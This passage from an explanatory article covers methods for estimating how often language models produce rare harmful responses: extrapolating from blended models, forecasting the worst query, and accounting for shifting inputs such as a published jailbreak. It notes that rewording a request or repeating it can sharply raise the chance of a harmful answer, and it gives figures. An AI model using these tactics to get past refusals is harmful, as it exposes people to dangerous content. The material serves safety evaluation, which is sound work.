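They measure how often the blend complies with a harmful request at values of $\alpha$ where compliance is fairly common, fit a straight line to the logarithm of that rate, and extend it to $\alpha = 1$, which is the original model. If compliance is 30% at 0.5, 3% at 0.6 and 0.3% at 0.7, the extended line gives a rate of 3 in a million for the original model.

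Pernice and Aranguri tested this on requests that Qwen refused 100 times out of 100. Their estimates distinguished requests that Qwen would answer at least once in 100,000 attempts from those it wouldn't. They matched the AUROC of plain sampling with up to 30 times fewer responses. But AUROC measures only how the requests are ranked, so it would be the same if every estimated rate were ten times too low. The straight line is an empirical pattern observed in one pair of models.

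### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

An operator also needs to know how bad the worst query will be among many that nobody has tested. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a study led by Anthropic, start with each query's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces the harmful behaviour. They convert this probability $p$ into a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test set. If $Q_\psi(n)$ is the score that one query in $n$ exceeds, the line is

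$$\ln\frac{1}{n} = a\,Q_\psi(n) + b$$

Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least $10^{-8}$, and one in 1,000 has at least $10^{-6}$. Each tenfold increase in queries then multiplies the exponent by 0.75, so the forecast elicitation probability is $10^{-4.5}$ for the worst query in 10,000 and about $10^{-3.4}$, or 1 in 2,400, for the worst in 100,000.

Jones and colleagues used up to 1,000 queries about dangerous substances to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. For speed, they mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence. Forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. About a third of the forecasts were too low, compared with 72% for a simpler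 method that fits a curve to all the queries. In a smaller test that sampled real answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude.

| Method | What varies | Limit of the check | Assumption about inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Hilton | The input | One in a billion | Independent tokens from a known distribution |
| Angell and colleagues | The response | About one in 10,000 | One fixed query per estimate |
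| Yang and colleagues | The response | One in a billion | One fixed input per estimate |
| Pernice and Aranguri | The response | One in 100,000 | One fixed request per estimate |
| Jones and colleagues | The query | The worst of 90,000 queries | Test and deployment queries share a distribution |

### When the inputs change

Every overall harm rate is an average over inputs. If $D(x)$ is the probability of input $x$, then

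$$P(\text{harm}) = \sum_x D(x)\,P(\text{harm}\mid x)$$

Suppose ordinary queries produce a harmful response once in ten million, and a certain jailbreak works 5% of the time. If one query in a million contains the jailbreak, a billion queries produce about 150 harmful responses. If someone publishes the jailbreak and its share rises to one query in 1,000, a billion queries produce about 50,000, even though the model hasn't changed.

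Rewording a request can make a harmful answer much more likely, even when the new wording isn't designed as a jailbreak. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite each harmful request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from below one in a million to 19% with the worst rewrite. Ordinary sampling agreed with the high estimates, but the first figure is too small for their reference samples to confirm. An attacker can try many wordings and keep the best, so a low average over ordinary wordings offers little protection. An attacker can also repeat the same request, and one that works on average once in 10,000 attempts has a 63% chance of working at least once in 10,000.

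Jones and colleagues did not test changes in the kind of query. Angell and colleagues also forecast risk on unseen queries, but they split one collection of rewrites at random, so both halves had the same distribution. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) tested a change by fitting forecasts to 44 prompts from the mildest of five attack families and applying them to 891 prompts from the other four. For a model without special training, the forecast error was larger than with matching prompts in nine of ten runs. Training the model to make its failures easier to forecast reduced the error in every run, but that training used prompts like those expected in deployment.

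Ordinary use also changes. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) finds that the words, topics and grammar of text shift over time, and that accounting for the trend leads to better choices between models. Testing on recent traffic is one way to address this. OpenAI's *Deployment Simulation* describes replaying past conversations with a new model before its release. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail before launch* reports that the company tested this on four models with about 1.3 million conversations, and that it finalized its forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at real usage.

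In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the forecasts predicted the direction of change 92% of the time for behaviours whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5. The full paper (2026) attributes the largest errors mainly to differences between the replay and the live service. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Changes in what users asked were therefore a fairly small problem over that period.

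That is encouraging for behaviours common enough to measure. But even if all 1.3 million conversations had been used to test one model and some harm had appeared in none of them, the 95% upper bound on its rate would still be about 2,300 per billion conversations. Past conversations also can't include attacks that nobody had invented yet or uses that only a new model makes possible. OpenAI adds that outside evaluators usually can't see real conversations, because they are private.

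An operator can adjust for a new mix of known inputs by estimating harm separately for each kind of query and weighting the results by current traffic. In the jailbreak example, this gives the right answer if validation included the jailbreak. Otherwise, the estimate stays at one in ten million however common the jailbreak becomes.
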